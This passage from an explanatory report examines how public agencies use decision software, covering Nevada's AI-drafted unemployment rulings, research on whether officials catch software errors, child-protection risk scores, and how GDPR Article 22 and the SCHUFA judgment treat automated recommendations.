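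Caseworkers may also hesitate to contradict software they believe simply applies the law. De Troya and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the rules are correct but the citizen's data are out of date. Suppose the population register still lists a partner who moved out in January. Avola could apply the household income rule correctly and still advise the caseworker to refuse the claim. A caseworker who checks only the legal reasoning would miss the error.

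The city had no error rate for such mistakes. Asked in its impact assessment which error metrics it used, the city answered that errors happen, but that "it is so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The city would also need to record how often caseworkers depart from Avola's advice and whether the caseworker or Avola turns out to be right. Otherwise, a low number of overrides could mean either that Avola is usually correct or that caseworkers find it too much trouble to disagree.

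### How Nevada drafts its unemployment rulings

Nevada uses generative AI to draft full decisions. When someone appeals a decision about unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and issues a written ruling within 30 days. The state's employment department hired Google to provide software that would draft that ruling.

Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described the process in September 2024. It begins with the hearing transcript and case documents. The software searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals for relevant passages, and the model uses them to write a recommendation to approve, deny or modify the claim. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. The referee reads the draft and signs it if it is right. If the referee disagrees and revises it, the department investigates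 the discrepancy.

Accounts of the system's progress conflict. The state approved the contract in August 2024, and the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation expected to launch the system within several months. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), Carl Stanfield, the department's chief information officer, spoke as though referees were already using it. In *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a technology award, the department reported large time savings and better consistency.

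But in March 2026 the software was still a few weeks from use, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The department had delayed the launch because accuracy was lower than it wanted, and it had spent about $1.1 million of a planned $2.6 million. The results reported in 2025 therefore probably came from tests or limited trials. The department had begun using the software in appeals by September 2026, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026).

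The department tested the software on old appeals. In some cases, the software cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to use information from all the documents. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, told The Nevada Independent that the department had fixed both problems, but that teaching the software to rule accurately "is taking a lot longer than we thought".

The main safeguard is that a referee must approve every ruling, and the department said two state workers would take part in the process. A committee was to check for bias and invented facts weekly while the department adjusted the model, then quarterly after the launch. To protect privacy, the data must stay in the continental United States, the state controls the encryption keys, and the contract denies Google access to information that identifies claimants.

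The contract also required the software to reach decisions that state workers judged correct in at least nine out of ten cases, though the state wanted a somewhat higher rate. If the software only met the minimum, one draft in ten could propose the wrong result, so the system depends heavily on referees to find those drafts. A draft can also reach the right result for the wrong reason, and a test that only counts correct results would miss this.

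### How much time does a draft save?

The department's estimates have changed considerably.

| When and where | Estimate |
|---|---|
| September 2024, Gizmodo | In some cases, several hours of work would fall to five minutes |
| May 2025, Route Fifty | The software drafts in two minutes and the referee checks for three to five; the process is four times faster |
| 2025, Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation | Turnaround falls by up to 75 percent |
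| March 2026, The Nevada Independent | The software drafts in five minutes and human review can add 10 to 30; without AI, a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours |

A process that is four times faster takes 75 percent less time, so those two estimates agree. Cutting three hours to five minutes would be a 97 percent reduction, which can only describe the most favourable cases. On the March 2026 figures, a three-hour ruling would take 15 to 35 minutes in total, still a large saving, but a simple ruling that used to take 10 minutes would take longer.

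Stanfield also credited the project with nearly clearing the state's backlog of appeals. But Sewell told Gizmodo that the backlog fell from more than 40,000 in 2023 to fewer than 5,000 by September 2024, before the software was in use. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent by the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll, gives a higher figure of more than 10,000 for the summer of 2024, but that still puts most of the decline before the software was in use.

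Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, objected that the promised savings happen only "if the review is very cursory". A hearing can last five hours. At about 150 spoken words a minute, the transcript would have 45,000 words, and a referee who reads 250 words a minute would need three hours to read it. Five minutes of reading would cover less than 3 percent of the transcript, and half an hour about a sixth.

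Stanfield answered that referees do not start from nothing because "they were there" at the hearing. This gives them an advantage over a VA official who sees a veteran's file for the first time. Fast drafting may help, since a referee can check the ruling while the testimony is fresh. The advantage is smaller if the referee hears other cases for two weeks before checking the draft, and referees do not have it when checking a long document that nobody discussed aloud.

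Shah's objection is strongest for short rulings and for cases in which most of the work is rereading evidence. A draft can save time even with a careful review if the referee remembers the evidence well and would otherwise have spent hours looking up the law and writing. According to Stanfield, a simple ruling may take 15 minutes to write, while one with several witnesses can take a day. The department could therefore limit software drafting to longer cases, where a carefully checked draft would still save time.

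### Why fluent reasons can hide a missing fact

Suppose a warehouse worker named Dana Ruiz is fired for arriving late, is denied unemployment benefits, and appeals. The draft ruling finds that she received two written warnings and then arrived 40 minutes late on 3 March. It concludes that repeated lateness after a warning is misconduct, so she cannot receive benefits.

Every fact in the draft is true, and the conclusion seems to follow. But the draft omits a text message that Ruiz's supervisor sent her on the evening of 2 March, telling her to come in late. A copy is in an attachment that the software did not process. Nothing in the draft shows that the message is missing, because its reasons connect only the facts that the software found. To notice the omission, the referee has to remember the message or open the attachment.

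A missing fact can be harder for the referee to catch than an invented one, because there is no sentence to check against a source. A model that interprets the law more accurately still cannot use a document it never received. Nevada's software missed information from documents in its tests, so the department has good reason to keep checking for omissions even after the repair.

Some omissions are easier to spot when the software answers a fixed list of questions than when it writes a prose summary. The list might include "Did the employer permit the late arrival?" If the software answers "no evidence found," the referee knows what to look for, whereas a polished paragraph about Ruiz's warnings can leave the question out. Fixed questions only help with facts that someone thought to ask about, but the department could require the answers alongside the draft, with each one linked to a page.

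Factual mistakes are especially serious in these appeals because a court may be unable to correct them, even when a referee has signed a ruling based on an invented fact. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot replace a referee's view of the facts with its own.

Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reviewed the contract and security documents for The Nevada Independent. Son considered Google's platform secure but was concerned that the model could invent facts or be biased, and that reviewers might trust it too much. Strong encryption protects Ruiz's personal information but doesn't help the referee notice the text message.

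### Do drafts give officials more time for judgment?

The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation argues that having software draft decisions lets referees spend their time on work that needs a person: interpreting the law, assessing whether witnesses are credible, and making the final decision. It also expects the software to apply the law more consistently and to help train new staff. Stanfield added that the software can find a law that a referee has never seen.

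This case is reasonable, especially for an agency with few qualified referees and claimants who cannot pay rent while they wait. Amy Perez, who has worked on unemployment systems for Colorado and the US Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that the project could be worthwhile if people received their money sooner and referees had enough time and support to review cases thoroughly. She thought an agency should use such a tool only if it was at least as good as a person.

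Starting with a draft works less well when the decision depends on credibility, however. If Ruiz testifies that her supervisor also gave her permission by telephone, and the supervisor denies it, the software has to accept one account to propose a result, so the draft already contains an answer before the referee considers whom to believe. The software also works from a transcript, which may not show that a witness hesitated for ten seconds before answering.

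The department could instead have the referee record, immediately after the hearing, which witness was more believable and who should win. The software could then find the law and write up the reasons. This would keep much of the time saved on writing. It would also make it easier for the referee to disagree with the software, because the referee would have a view before reading a persuasive argument for the other side. The software could still alert the referee to a law that seemed to conflict with the result.

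Whether drafts free any time for judgment also depends on how the agency sets its targets. Suppose a ruling takes 90 minutes to write from scratch and 20 minutes to check as a draft, and one draft in ten is wrong. Writing ten rulings from scratch takes 900 minutes. Checking ten drafts takes 200 minutes and rewriting the wrong one takes another 90, for a total of 290 minutes. The agency saves about two-thirds of the time even if the referee finds every error.

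A referee who signs all ten drafts finishes in 200 minutes, an hour and a half sooner than one who finds the mistake. If the agency expects a ruling every 20 minutes, the referee who finds the mistake falls behind schedule. Driscoll made a similar point when he wrote that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts becomes "the bottleneck". In this example, a fair target would be at least 29 minutes a ruling, and the agency would have to allow more time if the drafts got worse.

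Agencies can raise workload targets for other reasons too. VA now expects its most experienced appeals lawyers to draft an average of four decisions a week instead of three, and it attributes the higher target to their ability. Kate Kovarovic, a lawyer who left the appeals board in January 2026, told The War Horse that tired lawyers would read files faster and miss things. If an agency responds to drafting software by assigning more cases, officials may have no more time for each difficult question than they had before.

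Nevada has not yet shown how its referees use the time. State senator Dina Neal told Nevada Current that nobody had reviewed how often the system failed or whether automation bias occurred. Another senator, Edgar Flores, said lawmakers had heard of people who could not reach a human during the appeals process. The article did not establish how many people this affected or whether the drafting software was responsible. In August 2026 a legislative committee approved Neal's request to draft a bill on transparency and bias in automated decisions for the session beginning in February 2027. Neal said she will ask for an audit if agencies tell her everything is fine.

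## Do officials correct the software's mistakes?

The earlier calculations of whether a review is worth its cost used invented figures for the share of mistakes that officials catch. Researchers often have to assume this figure too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error checks in the main US food-benefit programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors that software flags. If 80 of 100 warnings are real errors, reviewers then fix 64. If they caught only 30 percent, they would fix 24 for much the same effort.

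Researchers can measure the share of the software's mistakes that officials correct only if they know when the software was wrong. They can plant errors in a laboratory task, but a working agency seldom knows which of the software's recommendations are wrong. Most field studies therefore test whether decisions improve when officials can see the software's output.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research that separates two kinds of mistake. People make an error of commission when they follow bad advice. An official would make one by accepting the software's grade for Frank Holt's knee when that grade is too low. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the software did not flag it, such as a second injury in Holt's records when the software listed only the knee.

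### Checking AI-written notes and recommendations

Some social workers now use AI to draft case records from recorded interviews. *Making Visible, Making Invisible* describes a two-week trial with four social workers in South Korea who look after older people at home. The tool picked up information they had missed during interviews. The social workers had to reread the text when they entered the records into their usual systems, and they found and corrected the tool's errors as they did so.

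The social workers had an advantage over most reviewing officials because they had met the client. Even so, they began to check their own observations against the recording and the AI's citations, and to treat these as somewhat authoritative. A worker who remembers that a client looked frightened might leave that out if nothing in the transcript supports it. The trial had only four participants and no comparison group, so it cannot show how many errors went uncorrected.

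Councils in Britain already use such tools, but the evidence there is no more complete. Research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, found that the tools save time but can invent content. According to BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, the institute warned that employers and policymakers were leaving frontline staff to deal with these risks alone. CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law, noted in its summary of the research that evaluations mostly measure hours saved and assessments completed. There is almost no systematic evidence on whether the notes make decisions better or fairer. Some workers let the tool write the summary, while others use it only to record the meeting and write their own.

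A larger experiment tested recommendations about court cases. A default judgment is a ruling against a defendant who has not responded. In Los Angeles, only 6 percent of people sued over debts respond, so court staff have to check whether the company claiming the money has met the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) first audited 188 debt cases in which the court had ruled for the company, and found that people also miss many errors when they work without software. Of these cases, 4 percent had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, 10 percent should have led to a smaller award, and 32 percent contained errors that needed correcting before a judgment.

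The researchers then built an assistant that recommends whether each requirement is satisfied and cites the relevant passages. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 percent faster than those who worked without it. The biggest gains came on requirements that involve a long search through documents, where errors fell by as much as 62 percent.

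This is good evidence that the assistant helped, but an increase in accuracy does not prove that people corrected its mistakes. If an unaided reviewer is right 85 percent of the time and the software is right 95 percent of the time, a reviewer who accepts every recommendation without reading it will gain ten percentage points. Measuring correction requires looking separately at the cases where the software is wrong.

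The students also had more time and resources than court staff, who spend an average of four minutes on a case file of about 55 pages, or just over four seconds a page. The research assistants who checked the 188 cases took 14.1 minutes per case. Even if the software cut that by 25.9 percent, each case would take more than ten minutes. The experiment supports using the assistant for careful review, but it does not show what would happen if staff worked at their present speed.

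### What happens when experimenters plant errors

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring, some with AI suggestions and some without. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made the same mistake significantly more often than people who saw none. Written reasons from the AI increased this effect. Highlighting parts of the material had no noticeable effect.

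*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained planted errors. Participants were generally less accurate on the flawed work than on the sound work. An average across both kinds could therefore overstate a reviewer's ability to find errors, because someone who approves everything would judge all the sound work correctly.

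The effort needed to make a correction also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. The task was much simpler than deciding a benefit claim, and missed errors did not affect anyone's income. But the finding suggests that the effort of replacing a full draft is a real concern for agencies.

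These experiments show that bad advice can lead people to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. They are less useful for predicting how often trained officials will make such mistakes. Officials may know their subject better than the participants did and have more reason to be careful, but they may also have a backlog of cases and a manager who tracks how many they finish.

### A randomised trial in child protection

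The most detailed field evidence comes from child protection. Staff cannot investigate every report that a parent may be harming a child, so they choose which families an investigator will visit. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied teams of about five social workers in a large Colorado county. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022, covered 4,681 children, and randomly varied whether a team could see a risk score for a reported family.

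The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted how likely the authorities were to place the child in foster care within two years. It was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not take the new allegation into account. A score of 20 was not a recommendation to investigate, and the workers' training included examples of high-scoring families they should not investigate. The team heard the whole report read aloud before anyone looked up the score, and then had to reach a unanimous decision.

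Children whose families were in the group with scores later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 13 per 100 children instead of about 17. A difference at least this large would arise about 7 percent of the time if the score had no effect. The evidence is a little stronger for an index of six types of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores. The corresponding probability is 4.6 percent. The researchers had registered the six measures in advance but not this way of combining them, though most of the alternatives they tried gave similar results.

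The workers achieved this without following the score. They investigated about 30 percent of reports whether or not they could see it, and seeing it did not lead them to investigate more of the high-scoring children. But they chose differently among those children, and their decisions not to investigate seem to have become sounder. When the team could not see the score, the children it decided not to investigate despite a score of 20, the highest possible, went on to have much worse outcomes than average, by almost 0.6 standard deviations. When the team could see the score, the gap was only 0.1.

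Their notes suggest how this happened. When a score was available, teams were more likely to mention custody, other children in the home, and changes in the family's situation. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. The score may have saved workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the new allegation. But they could look up nearly all the same information themselves, so the trial cannot rule out that the score merely reminded them to consider the past.

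Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the highest-scoring 30 percent. The trial had no such group, because the law requires some investigations whatever the score. The teams with scores did slightly better than the most favourable estimate for the algorithm alone, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Using the algorithm alone, the county would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did. The trial gives fairly good evidence that the score helped the workers, and weaker evidence that the workers' judgment made children safer than the score alone would have.

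The trial took place in one county, which was 92 percent white, and only 170 of the children in the study were Black, so estimates of how the score affected racial disparities are uncertain. The trial also did not identify which scores were wrong, so it cannot show how often officials corrected them.

### Why similar scores had different effects elsewhere

Not all other agencies have seen the same benefit. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where teams could see a score in morning meetings but, because of a technical limitation, not in afternoon ones. They compared decisions from the morning and afternoon meetings, using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. The score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk families and more likely to choose a less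 intrusive form of investigation. It did not change decisions about higher-risk families, and its effects faded over time.

For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, about 207 reports, some with a risk score available. They found only two instances in which workers changed a decision because of a high score. Teams paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. When teams disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to old records and could not take account of the family's circumstances. They did not object in principle to using algorithms.

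The score appears less important in both studies than in the Colorado trial, but the findings are partly compatible. The number of investigations did not change in the trial either, and its benefit appeared in which children the teams chose. A score can also change the outcome by prompting a question about custody, and a count of explicit reversals would miss this if nobody said the score had changed their mind. The fading effect in Haim and Vaithianathan's county is harder to dismiss, since an agency that tests a tool for three months could overestimate its lasting effect.

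*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors used a score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Over 14 months, access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. These supervisors acted on high scores much more directly than the Colorado teams did. A ranking by risk may be more useful for deciding which cases need extra attention than for deciding whether an allegation justifies an investigation.

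### When the scores themselves were wrong

An older study comes closest to measuring whether officials in a working agency correct the software's mistakes. In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a risk score for reports of child maltreatment. For families with the highest predicted risk of a foster placement, the screen also showed a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation. The county later discovered that some database searches had wrongly returned zero, so staff had seen scores that were too high or too low.

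In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with what the staff had seen and done up to December 2017. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

| What the staff saw | Share of reports they investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label that should not have appeared | 57% |
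| Score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

Staff often noticed when a family's score was too low, and so avoided many errors of omission. They investigated these families about twice as often as others with similar displayed scores. More than half of those investigations led the county to offer services, compared with 15 percent for the other families in that range.

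Staff did less well when a score was too high. They were less likely to investigate when the label was wrong, but they still investigated 57 percent of those families. The call itself may have justified some of these investigations. Outside the top range of scores, staff did not clearly treat cases with overestimated scores differently from cases with accurate ones.

Before the tool arrived, staff investigated 58 percent of the families who would have qualified for the label, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore had reason to conclude that workers used both the score and their own judgment.

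It is less certain that staff recognized the scores as wrong. A worker who hears a caller describe a child in danger may investigate without giving the score much thought. The recalculated scores are also predictions, and some differed from the originals because information about the adults in a case had changed since the call. Among families who should have had the label, staff investigated about the same share whether the displayed score was high or low, so the displayed score cannot easily explain the whole increase from 58 to 71 percent. The families with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways.

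### Accepting advice that fits a stereotype

An official may correct mistakes about some people more readily than mistakes about others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, using three Dutch experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants each. In the first, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

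The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for this tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

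The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had used an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the first two experiments used ordinary citizens, and civil servants may have behaved differently from them even without the scandal.

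These results can be reconciled with *AI Knows Best?*, in which wrong suggestions clearly caused mistakes, because the two studies made different comparisons. The Dutch researchers asked whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human adviser, while the tutoring experiment compared people who had AI advice with people who had none. Someone can trust advice too much without trusting machines more than people. The Dutch participants also saw the contradictory evidence, which an official who receives a finished draft may not.

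*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's research centre, had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

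The design makes this a hard test because the bias shows only in the pattern across many applicants. A loan officer who sees one refusal may find no obvious error to correct. Comparing the recommendations for similar men and women would help more here than reviewing each one more carefully. The experiment also involved private-sector decisions, so its result does not give a discrimination rate for any public agency.

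People's own opinions can affect which advice they accept, even when no stereotype is involved. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) found that frontline officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgment. This protects applicants when the official is right and the software is wrong, but not when both are wrong in the same way. If each makes mistakes in 10 percent of cases, independently of the other, both will be wrong in only 1 percent. But if the same outdated assumption misleads both, they may be wrong in the same 10 percent.

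### How often should officials disagree?

A low number of overrides could mean that the software makes few mistakes or that officials miss many of them. The same would be true for the Dutch welfare tool Avola. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommended decisions and override 20. In the first office, the software made 20 mistakes, and officials corrected them all. In the second, it made 200, and officials corrected 20 and missed 180. Both offices have an override rate of 2 percent. The rate would also be 2 percent if officials had replaced 20 correct recommendations with wrong ones.

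A high override rate needs the same caution. Staff in Allegheny County closed, without investigating, about a third of the reports labeled "mandatory". They may have had good reason, because the score did not include what the caller had just said. A family with a long history could score very high even when the new report described nothing that the law counts as abuse. The reverse also happened in the Colorado trial, where the law required staff to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no history and a low score.

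The two reversals in Douglas County are similarly ambiguous. The teams may have ignored useful warnings, or their own decisions may already have been sound. To distinguish between these explanations, an agency has to find out which recommendations were wrong. This is also the first step in the method for linking overrides to final errors.

### What helps officials find mistakes?

Access to independent evidence probably explains much of why some results are more encouraging than others. In Allegheny County, staff could hear the allegation and open the records behind the score, so they could still see the family's real history when the faulty search returned a zero. VA officials who have only an incomplete evidence sheet are less able to spot mistakes until they open the file. The Allegheny study cannot prove that access made the difference, because all the staff had it, but it is hard to see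 how they could have recognised that scores were too low without it.

In the tutoring experiment, the AI's written reasons made people more likely to follow its mistakes. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Worledge and colleagues chose citations to the original documents for this reason. They also describe an experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting the important parts of a legal complaint cut the time needed by 30 percent without a measured loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. These are laboratory results, but they support helping officials check the file themselves instead of giving them a more persuasive account of it.

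Officials may also do better if they form a view first, since *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on wrong advice when they have to decide before seeing it. A Nevada referee could do this by recording which witness was more believable before opening the draft. The Colorado teams did something similar by listening to the full report before looking up the score, although they did not have to commit to a decision first.

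Telling people to think harder is less dependable. In the experiment on AI-written plans, which tested several prompts, people who had to consider the plan's assumptions were less accurate, after statistical adjustment, than people who received no prompt. Those who had to consider "what if" questions were slightly more accurate. Some of these differences could be due to chance. Adding a box that reads "I have considered the evidence" will probably do little, since an official can tick it without having considered the evidence.

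De-Arteaga and colleagues reviewed research, mostly from aviation and medicine, which found that people tend to rely more on software when they are short of time. Child protection teams also have only minutes for each decision, but several people share the work. One searches a database while another takes notes, and any of them can object. In the Colorado trial, the score reduced harm mainly in cases that took at least 15 minutes to discuss. This suggests that agencies should be careful about using a score to shorten discussions, because it seems to help most in the longer ones. The extra time may not be what improves decisions, though, since teams also spend longer on difficult cases.

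Training is difficult to separate from experience. The Allegheny staff had learned to make decisions before the score existed, so they knew how to read the underlying records. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people who joined later would do as well, but they could not tell from their study. The question will matter more as agencies hire officials who have never worked without the software. Practice on cases without a recommendation, and on cases with known errors, would at least let new officials learn what a mistake looks like. Colorado's training used a simpler version of this approach, with examples in which the score conflicted with the right decision.

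The effort of departing from advice has a clear effect in the labelling experiment, but the field evidence is less simple. Allegheny's staff departed from the "mandatory" label in about a third of cases despite needing a supervisor's approval. They had strong evidence of their own, and both a missed case of abuse and a needless investigation could do serious harm. Participants in the labelling experiment, by contrast, had little to gain from fixing an error. Nobody tested Allegheny's label without the approval rule, so the rule may have discouraged some justified overrides. Having to justify each override, which is the concern about Avola, could have the same effect.

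Review can also become tedious over time. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not see whether their corrections changed anything. The researchers added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read, and a way to share interesting examples with each other. Both made the work more engaging, but the tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered.

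The tutors had some reason to, because the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. The study was small and did not measure how many errors the tutors caught, so it cannot show that bored reviewers miss more. But an official who keeps reporting the same faulty rule and sees no change has little reason to report it again. The agency has to fix the rule and tell the official it has done so, because better screens cannot solve this problem.

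## When does the law treat a recommendation as the decision?

A law that restricts only decisions made by software alone is easy to avoid. An agency can have an official sign each result, and the decision is no longer solely automated, even if the official never opens the file. Since officials sometimes accept bad advice, a signature is weak evidence that anyone checked the case.

Counting every decision involving software as automated would not work either, because the restrictions would then cover an official who looked up an address in a database. Courts and lawmakers need a test for when a software recommendation is in practice the decision, and they have chosen quite different tests.

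### What Article 22 restricts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied to companies and public agencies since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Both granting and refusing disability benefit have legal effects, and the article does not distinguish between them.

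Although the article describes a right, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads it as a prohibition in principle, so a claimant does not have to object first. The agency must meet one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights.

Public agencies depend mainly on the last exception, authorisation by law, because a benefit claim is not a contract and an applicant who needs the money is hardly free to withhold consent. German tax law, for example, lets tax offices issue assessments automatically when nothing in the case calls for an official.

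A law that authorises solely automated decisions must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and challenge the decision. An agency also may not base such a decision on health data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Nearly every disability claim contains health data, so a general statute allowing automation may not be enough.

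### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. The CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors it had used and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

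If that argument were right, nobody could have given OQ a full explanation, because SCHUFA would have made no decision to explain and the lender would generally not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The court closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and SCHUFA produced that result automatically. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so the score significantly affected the applicant. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score like this, Article 22 applies to the score's calculation.

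The court treated the calculation of the score as the decision. That happened before any of the bank's staff were involved, so the court did not need to ask how carefully they reviewed each application, and a later signature could not change when the decision was made. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions to calculate the score at all. The German court doubted that national law provided one, because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. A benefits agency could have the same difficulty if its statute lets officials consult a risk score but does not authorise anyone to produce it.

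The judgment's implications are less clear for an agency that runs its own software. The court was worried about a gap in protection when three parties are involved, whereas a benefit claimant can demand an explanation from the same agency that produced the recommendation and approved it. But the court also reasoned that companies could avoid the restrictions if the law treated an influential score as mere preparation, and that reasoning applies equally within one agency. It would be odd if an agency could escape Article 22 by moving a contractor's software in-house.

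Parties can also dispute what "draws strongly" means. Suppose officials refuse 97 of every 100 claims that the software recommends refusing. If officials who see no recommendation refuse 95 of 100 similar claims, the software barely changes the results. If they refuse only 60, it probably accounts for 37 of the 97 refusals. The court relied on how often a low score led to a refusal and did not require this comparison, so a claimant could cite the 97 percent in either case. The agency would reply that its officials agree with the software because it is usually right.

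The test depends on what officials do with the output, so the same software could fall under Article 22 in one office and outside it in another. Its legal status could also change with no change in the code, for example if officials who used to read the file come to trust the recommendation and stop reading. An agency that checks the legal position only when it buys the software would miss that change.

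### Applying the test to the five outcomes

Suppose Frank Holt claims compensation for his knee from an agency in the EU. If the software grants the claim automatically, Article 22 plainly applies, because no official takes part and the grant entitles him to a payment, so the agency needs a law that authorises the automated decision. Holt may not care if he gets what he asked for, but he has reason to if the software gives him the lowest grade and he expected a higher one.

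A recommended decision most resembles the score in SCHUFA. If officials almost always follow a recommendation to refuse, Holt can argue that the recommendation was the decision. The argument is much weaker if the official examined the records and could easily have reached another result. In their guidelines on automated decisions, European data protection regulators likewise do not count a token gesture as human involvement.

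The judgment is harder to apply to a prepared case. SCHUFA's score gave banks a result to follow, but an official who receives a list of Holt's measurements still has to work out the grade. If the summary also marks some legal requirements as "satisfied", as VA's screens do, Holt could argue that the official drew strongly on those conclusions. He would have trouble proving it, because there is no recommended result to compare with the final one.

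Article 22 normally does not apply when the software stops a case and leaves the whole decision to an official. But if the software suspends an existing payment until staff can look at the case, the suspension is itself an automated adverse decision. A long delay might also count as a significant effect if it leaves someone without an income, although SCHUFA does not settle that.

Whether a medical referral counts as a decision depends largely on what happens to people who don't attend. Inviting Holt to have his knee measured does not decide his claim. But if the software orders the examination with no official involved, and the agency refuses people who miss their appointments, Holt can lose his benefit because of that order. A court might still consider one routine appointment too minor to count.

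### Decisions with several stages

Each of these answers assumes that a case has a single outcome and that one can say who produced it. Binns and Veale questioned that assumption in *Is that your final decision?* (2021), an analysis of Article 22 published before the SCHUFA judgment. They pointed out that many decisions pass through several stages, some automated and some not, and that the stages affect people differently.

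Software may make the final decision in some cases while officials review the others. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims. Its software refuses 50 for failing an administrative check, and officials carefully examine the other 950. The agency can truthfully say that people decide 95 percent of its claims, but no official reviewed the 50 that were refused by software. Article 22 protects individuals, so it makes more sense to ask whether a person took part in deciding a particular claimant's case than whether people take part in general.

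An early automated step can also rule out later outcomes. Suppose the software assigns Holt to a fast track on which officials can only refuse the claim or award the lowest grade. The official reads the whole file carefully and awards the lowest grade. Her review is meaningful within those limits, but the software had already ruled out a higher grade. A regulator who examined only her review would find nothing wrong.

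Binns and Veale also asked whether the significance of a step depends on its possible or actual effects. If an agency refers 100 people to investigators based on a fraud score, and the investigators clear 90, the other ten may lose their benefits. The 90 may have suffered only a delay and some unpleasant letters. If only actual effects count, the agency cannot know in advance whose cases need a legal basis, but counting possible effects extends the restrictions to many people whom the score never harmed.

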